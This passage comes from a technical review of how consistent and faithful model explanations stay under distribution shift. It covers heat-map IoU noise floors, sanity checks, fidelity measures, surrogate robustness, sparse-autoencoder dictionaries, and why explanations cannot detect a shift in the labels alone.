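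The inputs must stay the same when a tester measures the effect of the seed. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 paper on feature rankings, reports on 50 models trained on the same data and tested on the same cases. The order was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, and for 37% when each seed also had its own train-test split. A tester who used the higher figure as the noise floor could mistake a real change for noise.

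In very small datasets, the noise can be extreme. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select features related to heat stress in corals, and the features selected with different seeds overlapped no more than random selections would. Averages over a dataset can be steadier than individual heat maps, which can vary from one training run to the next. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their attributions and correlates the rankings of different models. Its main correlations were highly stable across seeds.

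Each comparison needs its own noise floor. For a two-model comparison, the tester can retrain on the old data with new seeds. If heat maps from those models have an average IoU of 0.60 and retraining on the new hospital's data gives 0.58, the new data have made little visible difference. For a paired comparison, the tester can scan each slide twice on the same scanner. For a population comparison, the tester need only divide one hospital's patients at random into two groups and compare them.

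### Chance and randomised weights

Some similarity arises by chance. If two heat maps each highlight a random 20% of the pixels, about 4% of all pixels are highlighted in both and 36% in at least one. The expected IoU is therefore about 0.11. If each map highlights a share p of the image, the chance level is

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

The IoU expected by chance rises quickly with the highlighted area, to 0.33 when each map covers half the image and 0.67 when each covers 80%. An IoU of 0.6 is therefore well above chance for small highlighted areas but no better than chance for very large ones.

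Random pixels are also an easy baseline to beat, because heat maps are smooth and, on chest X-rays, may all highlight the middle of the picture. A stricter baseline pairs each heat map with one from a different patient. If two maps of the same patient are no more similar than maps of two different patients, the score reflects patterns that all the maps share.

A heat map may also depend mostly on the image and very little on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input. If a heat map reflects what the network has learned, this should change it substantially. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the resulting heat maps with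 those of normally trained networks.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same maps after researchers randomised the network's weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without training. Such a method could look consistent when developers retrain a model or a hospital changes its scanner, only because the outlines in the image have stayed the same.

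When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in many layers, the Integrated Gradients heat map still showed the outline of a bird. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture itself can dominate the map's appearance. The map's Spearman correlation with the original stayed high if the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, but with the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A consistency score for such maps is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states whether it includes the signs.

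*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the effect of random weights varied between detectors for the same attribution method, and one detector failed the check. It concluded that testers should repeat the check for every combination of model and method. The check also helps to interpret a paired comparison. If a network with random weights gives equally consistent heat maps for two scans of a slide, the consistency is no evidence about what the trained network learned. Passing the check rules out only this problem and does not replace a fidelity test.

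### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Many comparisons end with a statistical test, but finding no significant difference does not establish that explanations are consistent, because a small study can easily miss a large difference. In a very large study, even a tiny difference can be significant, as with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In Watson and colleagues' comparisons of different networks, every p-value was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. They point out that such results cannot show which type of model has the more consistent explanations.

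To establish consistency, the tester has to decide in advance how large a change would matter. Suppose repeat scans on one scanner have an average IoU of 0.80, and the tester decides that a drop of up to 0.05 on a new scanner is acceptable. With 20 slides, the measured drop is 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.04 to a drop of 0.12. The drop is not statistically significant, but it could be more than twice the acceptable size, so the test has not shown consistency. With 400 slides, the measured drop is 0.02, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.038. This drop is statistically significant, but the whole interval is below 0.05, so the tester can call the explanations consistent.

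The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they can widen it until the model passes. It is reasonable to base its size on the noise floor and the purpose of the explanation. The sample size should count slides or patients, since patches from one slide are not independent and counting them separately would make the interval too narrow.

### Stability that depends on the attribution method

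Even with these controls, a result may hold for only one attribution method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers shouldn't claim explanations are stable in general after testing only one method.

Their evidence comes from three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. All three started with ImageNet weights. Training updated only the final classification layer for ten rounds, then the whole network for another ten. Elangovan and Ting compared heat maps of the same X-rays from rounds 8 and 19, so this is a two-model comparison. They used LayerCAM, which weights each position in a network's internal grids by its own gradient, and Grad-CAM++, which weights whole grids using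 higher-order gradients. They scaled each map from 0 to 1, kept the areas above 0.2 and calculated their IoU.

They included only the X-rays that all three networks classified correctly in both rounds, which left 2,430 of 3,354. They also gave more weight to the rarer classes. The table shows the resulting IoU and the Pearson correlation between the full heat maps, which measures how closely their values follow a straight-line relationship.

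| Network | LayerCAM, IoU | Grad-CAM++, IoU | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by IoU, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is the least stable under both. All three had an AUC above 0.99 after training, so these differences did not show up in their predictive scores.

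The change in which network ranks first depends on tuberculosis, which accounts for 4.2% of the test images but 52.8% of the weight, and contributes more than the whole of InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM. In the paper's image-by-image comparison, that lead is only 0.019, while DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ is 0.127. It is safer to conclude that the two networks are nearly tied under LayerCAM and that DenseNet201 is clearly ahead under Grad-CAM++. This still supports the main argument, because InceptionV3's score depends heavily on the method, while DenseNet201's hardly does.

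The choice of similarity measure matters just as much. Under both attribution methods, ranking the networks by correlation exactly reverses their ranking by IoU. One possible reason is that the highlighted areas are large. The paper does not give their size, but two random maps that each cover 87% of the image would have an IoU of about 0.77. The paper also reports no repeat training with other seeds, so readers cannot tell how much of each change is random variation between training runs.

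The experiment compares training phases on the same X-rays, not different domains. Keeping only correctly classified images makes sense for this purpose because it prevents corrected mistakes from affecting the comparison. In a test of distribution shift, the same filter would remove the failures that the test is meant to find. A model could give very different heat maps whenever it made a mistake at the new hospital and still get a perfect consistency score.

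Elangovan and Ting want researchers to report at least two attribution methods with different mathematical foundations, and device makers to name their method when they apply for approval. To the objection that one method is enough if the tester chooses it to suit the network and the medical task, they reply that no accepted rules exist for making this choice, and that InceptionV3 scored high under LayerCAM but not under Grad-CAM++.

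The opposing view is right about claims limited to one named explanation method. If a hospital's software only ever shows Grad-CAM++ maps, the hospital needs a test of Grad-CAM++, and poor results with LayerCAM need not matter. Elangovan and Ting accept such claims. Their objection applies when someone tests one method and then calls the model itself stable, or when the software later switches to another method.

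### Consistency that depends on the domain

The noise floor can also change between domains. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the goal difference in a football match from 17 event counts, such as passes, tackles and saves. They used about 5,400 matches from the top five European leagues for training, then applied the models, without retraining, to 17 matches played by a university team in Taiwan.

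Each model was trained five times with different random seeds, and the Spearman correlation was calculated between the resulting SHAP rankings. For a neural network, the average correlation was 0.909 on league matches but only 0.231 on university matches. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it was 0.990 on league matches and 0.988 on university matches.

A tester needs to measure the noise floor in each domain. In the league, two rankings from the neural network should correlate at about 0.9, but at the university, even two networks that differ only in their seed disagree about the ranking. A tester who measured the noise floor only on league matches would therefore see a much lower correlation between league and university rankings and could wrongly conclude that the shift had changed what matters in a match.

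The random forest's rankings were stable across seeds but not across explanation methods. Tsai and colleagues compared SHAP with a score that measures how much the prediction changes when one event count is moved towards a value typical of a strong league performance. For the forest, the two rankings correlated at 0.932 on league matches and 0.420 on university matches. With 17 features, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the lower figure establishes neither agreement nor a complete lack of it. Part of the drop may come from the score, because its target values are based on league matches and may require much larger changes to university data.

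Tsai and colleagues suggest that unstable explanations indicate that university football has no settled hierarchy of important events. But the models were never trained on university matches, so the rankings mainly show how models of professional football behave on unfamiliar data. Neural networks that make similar predictions on league matches can extrapolate differently to university matches. A decision tree's prediction stays constant beyond the range of its training data, which could keep a forest's rankings stable whether or not its predictions are accurate.

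The small number of university matches may also have contributed, since an average over 17 matches is noisier than one over hundreds. Repeating the test on random sets of 17 league matches would show how much this matters. The study does not report prediction errors for the university matches, so it cannot show whether the forest, whose rankings were more stable, also made better predictions.

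## Checking that explanations still describe the model after a shift

An explanation can stay the same after a shift because nobody has updated it. If a hospital retrains its tumour classifier but keeps the old list of the most important features, the list is consistent but may no longer describe the classifier. Newly generated heat maps can also mislead if they highlight the same regions as before even though those regions now affect the output less. High fidelity at the old hospital does not guarantee high fidelity at a new one, so the tester has to measure it again there.

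### How fidelity tests work

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two widely used measures of fidelity in 2020. Both compare the model's confidence in its predicted class before and after a tester alters the input. Let x be the input, ŷ the class the model predicts for it, and R the features the explanation ranks highest. Then

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | only R),

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without R).

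If R contains what the prediction depends on, keeping only R should barely lower the confidence, and removing R should lower it a lot. A good explanation therefore has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

Suppose the tester divides a tissue patch into ten squares, and the classifier gives a tumour probability of 0.90. The heat map ranks two squares highest. Greying out the other eight leaves a probability of 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. Greying out only the top two leaves 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.40. At the new hospital, a similar patch also scores 0.90 and has an identical heat map, but greying out the top two squares leaves 0.85, so comprehensiveness has fallen to 0.05.

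In a deletion test, the tester removes the squares one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.65, then 0.50, then 0.45, the drops from the starting value are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45, and their average is 0.37. Averaging over several steps keeps the result from depending on one arbitrary cut-off.

Some researchers also normalise the scores by the confidence the model loses when they remove everything. If a completely grey patch scores 0.30, that loss is 0.60. Normalised comprehensiveness is then 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.83. Higher is better for both.

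All these tests need an explanation that singles out parts of the input, so they don't apply directly to written reasoning.

### Altered inputs are unfamiliar too

A patch with grey squares looks unlike any patch in the training data, so it is out-of-distribution even when the original patch is not. The model's confidence may fall because the tester removed evidence of a tumour, or because the model handles grey squares badly.

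In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that this way of putting the problem is too weak. They say the cause of the drop is clear for a given trained model, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. Those data contain nothing about inputs with missing parts, so the model's output on such inputs depends heavily on things like its random starting weights.

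One example is BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a placeholder, so the placeholder becomes the entire input. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for a symbol that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, makes such inputs familiar to the model. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label in which a placeholder replaces a random 50% to 95% of the words. This lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. However, to use it on a classifier it has already bought, a hospital would have to retrain the classifier, and would then be testing a different model. The altered copies also come from the training domain, so a greyed-out patch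 with a new stain may still be unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed an earlier remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test image, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with gaps, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed features carried information about the label. However, ROAR can only judge a large set of explanations at once, and its result describes the retrained model. Suppose stain and nuclei both predict tumour, and the original model relies entirely on stain. If stain is removed, accuracy may barely fall because the retrained model can use nuclei instead, even though the explanation was right about the original model.

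Neither remedy suits a model that has to work in a new domain without retraining. A more practical control is to also remove random features, separately in each domain. If greying out random squares lowers the model's confidence as much as greying out the highlighted ones, the tester has learned nothing from the heat map about which squares matter.

### Higher fidelity scores on unfamiliar text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected fidelity to fall outside the training domain, as accuracy does. They fine-tuned BERT on each of six sentiment datasets. Three had two classes: single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), IMDB film reviews, and Yelp reviews. The other three had three classes and contained Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods, and musical instruments. They tested each model on its own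 dataset and on the two others with the same number of classes, which gave twelve out-of-domain tests.

They compared five attribution methods with a random ranking of the words. Two use attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each word as it processes the others. One uses these weights unchanged, and the other, scaled attention, multiplies them by their gradients. The remaining three are Integrated Gradients; the input multiplied by its gradient; and DeepLift, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a blank input. The scores were normalised and averaged over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

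Fidelity was often higher outside the training domain. Across five methods and twelve out-of-domain tests, comprehensiveness rose in 41 of 60 comparisons and sufficiency in 21 of 60. The models' F1 scores fell in all twelve tests, by up to 10.7 points, yet a tester who looked only at comprehensiveness could conclude that the explanations had improved.

This conclusion would be hasty because the random ranking's comprehensiveness also rose in ten of the twelve tests. The table gives comprehensiveness for the model trained on Yelp.

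| Test data | Random ranking | DeepLift | DeepLift minus random | Scaled attention | Scaled attention minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| SST | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| IMDB | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

DeepLift's score rises on both unfamiliar collections, but its lead over random ranking stays the same. Across all 60 comparisons, subtracting the random score reduces the number of increases from 41 to 21. Many of the remaining differences are only one or two hundredths.

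One likely cause is that a model is less confident on unfamiliar text, so removing any words, important or not, changes its prediction more. Normalisation can raise the score further. Suppose removing the top words lowers confidence by 0.20 in both domains. If blank text would lower confidence by 0.60 in the old domain, the normalised score is 0.33. If the model starts out less confident in the new domain, and blank text would lower confidence by only 0.30, the score is 0.67, twice as high even though the explanation is no better.

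Some of the increase may be real. Scaled attention's lead over random ranking nearly doubled when the Yelp model was tested on IMDB reviews. The model may have relied on a few familiar words, such as "superb", and scaled attention may have identified them. Scaled attention was also the only method that beat random ranking in every test on both measures. Other methods sometimes did worse than random ranking. When the model trained on instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, random ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, against 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention.

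Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method out-of-domain only if it scores above random, and treating a larger margin over random as a sign of greater fidelity. But scoring above random is a weak test. Hase and colleagues compared methods with random search, which tries many random selections of words and keeps the one with the best fidelity score. With equal computing budgets, only their own search procedure consistently beat random search, while LIME and Integrated Gradients did not.

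Select-then-predict models do not need deletion tests, because the selection is part of the prediction. An extractor picks some of the words, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. Chrysostomou and Aletras call such models inherently faithful and instead measure how much accuracy they lose. HardKuma, which trains the extractor and classifier together, had an F1 score 2.6 points below that of a comparable model that saw the full text, averaged over the six training domains. The average gap on out-of-domain data was 2.2 points. The largest gap was 11.2 points, for the model trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB reviews, where HardKuma used only 4.7% of the text.

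FRESH, which trains a separate classifier on the top-ranked words from an attribution method, gave more mixed results. With scaled attention and 20% of the words, the version trained on SST scored 88.1 on Yelp, compared with 87.9 using the full text. The version trained on Yelp, with 10% of the words, scored only 59.3 on SST, compared with 86.8 using the full text. Chrysostomou and Aletras describe select-then-predict models as comparable to full-text models out-of-domain, which is fair for the averages but not for every pair of domains. FRESH also guarantees fidelity only for the classifier. The extractor still reads the whole text, so its choice of words may depend on words it leaves out.

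### Old explanations and retrained models

Developers often retrain a model in response to a shift, which may make its old explanations unusable. Ozechi's fraud study tested this across its four time windows, each with 59,054 payments and many shifted features.

The detector is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each payment stands alone. Unusual payments separate after few splits and get a high anomaly score. The explanation method, ExIFFI, gives a feature more credit when a split on it separates a payment from many others. After replacing a payment's top five features with their training medians, Ozechi measured fidelity as

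|new score − old score| / old score.

The explanations identified features that affect the anomaly score. Replacing the top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, and replacing the top 20 changed it 12.2 times as much as replacing 20 random ones.

For the unchanged detector, replacing the top five features changed the score by an average of 3.49% in the first window and 3.17% in the last, which is the 9.1% fall in fidelity mentioned earlier. Worse explanations may not account for all of this fall. Over the same period, the top five features' share of total importance fell from 0.18 to 0.17 as importance spread over more features. If the detector's decisions really did come to depend on more features, even an accurate explanation would score lower in a test that replaces only five.

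To test old explanations on new models, Ozechi took the features ranked highest for the original detector, replaced them, and had a retrained detector score the payment again. The score changed by about 3%, compared with about 4% for the retrained detector's own top features and 0.2% for random ones. The old explanations therefore had 72% to 77% of the effect of the new ones. This gap did not widen over the four windows, so the loss seems to come from switching models and not from the age of the explanation. (The paper is inconsistent about the retraining data, which it describes in one place as a single window and in another as all data up to that window.)

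Ozechi attributes these changes to the inputs alone, based on two pieces of evidence. The first is the domain-classifier test, which can miss a change confined to a few frauds. The second is a separate random forest, trained on data from the training period to predict fraud, whose AUC did not fall significantly in any later window. Yet the area under the isolation forest's precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises how many of its alarms are genuine as it catches more of the fraud, fell by 46% between the first and last windows. Across all the detectors, including retrained ones, PR-AUC fell by 45% to 49%.

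These results can both be right. The share of fraudulent payments fell from 4.32% to 3.75%, which could lower precision by at most 14% if the detector still caught the same share of frauds and raised false alarms at the same rate. The rest of the fall in precision must come from changes in how the detector scores fraudulent and genuine payments. An isolation forest is trained without fraud labels and scores payments by how unusual they are. If customers start making a new kind of genuine payment, these payments get high anomaly scores and displace frauds at the top of the list, even if P(Y|X) has not changed.

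But the evidence for a stable P(Y|X) is also weaker than Ozechi suggests. AUC counts every pair of a fraudulent and a genuine payment equally, so it can stay the same even as more of the highest-ranked payments are false alarms. The random forest is also a different model from the one whose performance fell. Reporting PR-AUC for the random forest would have been a better check. The study shows that fidelity and detection declined together, but not that a change in the inputs alone caused either decline.

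### Explanations that are models themselves

Some explanations are surrogates, which are simple models fitted to imitate a complicated one. A surrogate might be a short list of rules that reproduces most of a neural network's decisions. Its fidelity is usually measured as the share of cases in which its prediction matches the original model's.

A surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still rely on the wrong feature, as Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) show in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*. Suppose that dark stain and crowded nuclei always occur together in the training data, and that the classifier uses stain while the surrogate uses nuclei. The two models agree on every patch, so no fidelity test on this data can reveal the mistake. At a hospital where stain and nuclei are independent and each occurs in half the patches, the two models agree only half the time.

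Their method, ROPE, looks for the surrogate with the best worst-case fidelity. It considers every shift that changes a few features by a limited amount, and chooses the surrogate E that minimises the largest resulting disagreement with the original model B:

min over E of [max over shifts δ of the average loss between E(x + δ) and B(x + δ)].

In practice, ROPE minimises an easier-to-compute upper bound on this quantity. A surrogate that uses nuclei would do badly here, because changing only the stain would alter the classifier's prediction but not the surrogate's.

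Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of 31,000 bail defendants, 19,000 school students and 22,000 patients. For each dataset, they fitted explanations of a neural network on one group, such as defendants in one state, and measured their fidelity on another. The table shows the bail results, including those for MUSE, another method that produces rules.

| Explanation | Fidelity in the original state | Fidelity in the other state |
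|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Across the three datasets, fidelity fell by 12% to 19% for LIME and SHAP, 21% to 23% for MUSE and 0% to 7% for ROPE. On the student data, the fidelity of ROPE's single logistic regression did not fall, but it was low from the start: the regression agreed with the network on only 57% of students in each district. The versions of ROPE with several local models are more useful, since their fidelity was about as high as that of LIME and SHAP in the original group and higher in the new one.

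The researchers also used LIME and SHAP in an unusual way. They computed explanations for a few representative cases, then gave each new case the explanation from the nearest one. A hospital that computes a new explanation for every patient might not see the same loss.

### A theorem about reweighted data

A surrogate that performs as well as the original model on the training data can still fail when the mix of cases changes. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a version of this under three conditions:

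- The loss for each case lies between 0 and some maximum B.
- On the training distribution P, the average losses of the surrogate and the original model differ by at most ε.
- There is a region A of the data where the surrogate's average loss exceeds the original model's by at least δ, and δ is larger than ε.

Now draw a share λ of the cases from A and the rest from P. In the cases from P, the surrogate's average loss can be lower than the original model's by at most ε. In the extra cases from A, it is higher by at least δ. On the new mix, the surrogate's excess loss is therefore at least

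λδ − (1 − λ)ε ≥ λδ − ε.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the surrogate makes 50 more errors per 100 cases in A than the original model. If 10% of the cases come from A, the excess error rate is at least 4 percentage points. Guaranteeing an excess of 20 points would require 42% of the cases to come from A, which is no longer a small shift.

The theorem limits the change in the original model's loss under the reweighting to λB, which is a weaker claim than Li's description of the model as unaffected. In the example, the model's error rate could change by up to 10 points, more than the guaranteed gap of 4. The theorem also shows only that a harmful mix exists, and a new hospital's patients may not resemble it.

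The theorem has two further limits. Its losses compare predictions with true labels, while fidelity compares the surrogate with the model. A surrogate with a higher loss than the model in A must disagree with the model there, but the theorem does not cover a surrogate that disagrees by being right more often. Reweighting also can make rare cases common but cannot produce cases missing from the training data, such as patches with only one of the two features in the stain and nuclei example.

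Li proposes generating a set of explanations with a language model and combining them, instead of using a single explanation. This may well average out some errors. But the combined explanation is also a single explanation, so the same theorem applies if it still leads to worse predictions in some region.

In *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) train a second network alongside the predictor to estimate the predictor's loss on each input. They measure a feature's importance by how much the estimated loss rises when they mask that feature. The method needs no labels or retraining in the new domain, and they report higher fidelity than existing methods under several shifts. But the loss estimator also learned from the original data, so its accuracy in a new domain needs checking as well.

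### Dictionaries of internal features

Fitted explanations can also describe what happens inside a model. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, so that adding up a few of them in the right amounts nearly reproduces any given list. If h is the list of activations, W the dictionary and z the strength of each feature, then

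h ≈ Wz + b,

where b is a constant and most entries of z are zero. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for, such as a nationality or a grammatical form. A related tool, the transcoder, predicts a layer's output from its input in the same way.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains geometrically why such a dictionary fails on other kinds of text. Activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and training fits the dictionary to the directions that matter for the training text. Activations on other text, such as financial filings, may vary along different directions, and the dictionary misses whatever lies outside the directions it was fitted to.

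Take the simplest case, in which all activations lie along one line and the dictionary has a single direction. If a shift turns the line by 30 degrees, the dictionary misses sin²(30°), or a quarter, of the activations' squared length. For r directions, Lim and colleagues define a gap Δ between the dictionary's main directions and those of the new activations, and prove that

(γ/2) Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ_max − λ_min)/2) Δ².

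The excess loss is how much more the dictionary's main directions miss than the best r directions would. The λ values measure how strongly the new activations extend in each direction, and γ is the r-th largest λ minus the next largest. The result requires γ to be positive, so that the main directions stand out from the rest.

Their Geometry-Adaptive Explainer repairs the dictionary in two steps. It first rotates the dictionary onto the main directions of the new activations while keeping it as close as possible to the original. It then adjusts the dictionary's individual directions to reproduce the new activations better. Neither step changes the strengths z. The repair needs about 2,000 unlabelled sets of activations and took less than three seconds for each of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B.

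To measure fidelity, Lim and colleagues removed the top 32 features and recorded the normalised fall in the model's score for its output. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, the repair raised GPT-2's fidelity score from 0.737 to 0.963 with a transcoder. On financial filings, it raised Pythia's from 0.828 to 1.652. The larger Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 0.789 to 0.794. The main comparisons cover only shifted text, so they show that the repair helped but not how much the shift had reduced fidelity.

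The geometric gap is also an imperfect guide to fidelity. On GPT-2, the rotation alone closed the gap completely but lowered fidelity from 0.74 to 0.44. The adjustment alone raised fidelity to 0.85 but left most of the gap open. The two steps together raised fidelity to 0.96, the highest result, and left a gap smaller than the original but above zero. The theorem concerns how well the dictionary reproduces activations, not whether it finds the features that determine the output.

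In one of their examples, GPT-2 responds to a prompt with "American". The original and repaired dictionaries gave the same top three features with the same strengths, so a consistency check on the feature lists would have found no difference. But with the original dictionary, those features appeared to favour unrelated words over nationalities (a score of −0.55), while with the repaired one they favoured nationalities (+1.39).

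### Choosing a fidelity criterion

Even in one domain, tests can rank explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight criteria and sorts them into three families.

| Family | What a good explanation should achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attribution values predict how the output changes | Infidelity, the average squared error of those predictions |
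| Dependence | Changing the selected features changes the output | Comprehensiveness |
| Retained support and invariance | The selected features keep the output high on their own, or changing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency |

Suppose a patch contains two clusters of crowded nuclei and an area of damaged tissue. Either cluster is enough for a tumour probability of 0.60, and the damaged tissue raises it to 0.90. Without either cluster, the probability is 0.10. One explanation selects the first cluster and another selects the damaged tissue. Keeping only the first cluster gives 0.60, while keeping only the damaged tissue gives 0.10, so the cluster is the better explanation by sufficiency. But removing the first cluster leaves the probability at 0.90, because the second cluster is still there. Removing the damaged tissue lowers it by 0.30, so the damaged tissue is the better explanation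 by comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is wrong. "This cluster matters" could mean that the prediction depends on the cluster or that the cluster is enough to support the prediction. The right test depends on which meaning the user needs. A developer who wants to know whether removing the stain would change the diagnosis needs a test of dependence. A pathologist who plans to inspect only the highlighted region needs to know whether that region is enough to support the diagnosis.

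Rules and the purpose of the explanation can narrow the choice further. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. They illustrated the method with a profile well above the approval threshold, but Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to it, because the reasons should show where the application fell short.

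It is harder to decide how explanations should treat features that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 points equally, 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed item. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

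Testing one feature at a time does not always work. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the choice open and ask lenders to justify it.

A tester who compares fidelity across hospitals has to use the same criterion and reference for each one. Otherwise, a change in the score may come from the test rather than the explanations.

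## Does a stable explanation mean a trustworthy model?

Suppose a newly equipped hospital compares its heat maps with those from the old hospitals and finds no meaningful difference. Its staff also grey out the highlighted squares, and the tumour probability falls as much as it did at the old hospitals. An argument that doctors can now trust the diagnoses would go like this:

1. The explanation is faithful in both domains.
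2. The explanation is consistent between them.
3. So the model relies on the same features in both.
4. Those features predict the label in the new domain.
5. So users can trust the predictions there.

Consistency (step 2) supports only step 3, and only if step 1 holds, because two unfaithful heat maps can match without revealing anything about the model. Inferring trustworthy predictions from consistent explanations also assumes step 4, a claim about tissue and disease that comparing heat maps does not test.

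### Weak points in the argument

Doctors who read heat maps usually can't measure their fidelity, though testers can. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify charts of a value over time. Each explanation highlighted part of a chart, and the highlighting overlapped the part that determined the decision by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. The experiment involved no distribution shift, but it suggests that asking users is a poor way to find out whether a shift has lowered fidelity.

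Step 3 is not trivial, even though an unchanged model applies the same rule at every hospital, because parts of a rule can matter only for certain inputs. For example, a classifier's response to air bubbles makes no difference until a hospital's slides contain some. Faithful and consistent explanations are evidence that the parts that matter have not changed, but only at the level of detail the explanations provide. Even if heat maps highlight the nuclei at both hospitals, the classifier could be responding mainly to their shape at one and to their colour at the other.

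Step 4 needs care because a useful feature does not have to predict the label by itself. Suppose the measured darkness of a nucleus is its own darkness plus the stain's, and the model corrects for the stain by subtracting the darkness of nearby healthy tissue. The darkness of the healthy tissue doesn't predict cancer by itself, but ignoring it would make the predictions worse. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. A heat map that highlights it could look like evidence of a shortcut even though the model is correctly adjusting for the stain.

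A feature can also be reliable without causing the disease. In an example from Clark and colleagues, a genetic disposition causes both the symptoms behind a diagnosis and changes visible in medical images. The images predict the diagnosis wherever the same biology holds. Clark and colleagues write that attribution methods "are not intended to detect distribution shifts", so the user has to judge whether such a link will last.

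Even if the features still predict the label, step 5 can fail because the model combines them in proportions that suited the old data. For example, label shift can leave the predicted probabilities far too high.

### Why explanations cannot reveal a change in the labels alone

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, define an attribution method as a function of the input, the model and the model's output for a chosen class. In symbols, the explanation is

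e = E(f, x, k),

where f is the model, x the input and k the class to explain. If k is the class the model predicts, then f and x determine it, so the explanation depends only on f and x. Some methods also use reference data or random numbers, but neither contains the true labels of the new cases.

Suppose two domains have the same P(X) but different P(Y|X), and we draw n inputs from each. The two samples of inputs have the same distribution, so applying the same model and explanation method to both produces explanations e_1, …, e_n with the same distribution. Any statistic T(e_1, …, e_n), such as an average, a ranking or a measure of how far the explanations are from the old ones, therefore also has the same distribution in both domains.

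Accuracy does depend on the labels. If ŷ(x) is the predicted class, accuracy equals

Σ P(x) × P(Y = ŷ(x) | x),

summed over all inputs. With P(X) fixed, it can take any value from 0, when the label never matches the prediction, to 1, when it always does. Every one of these cases produces the same distribution of explanations.

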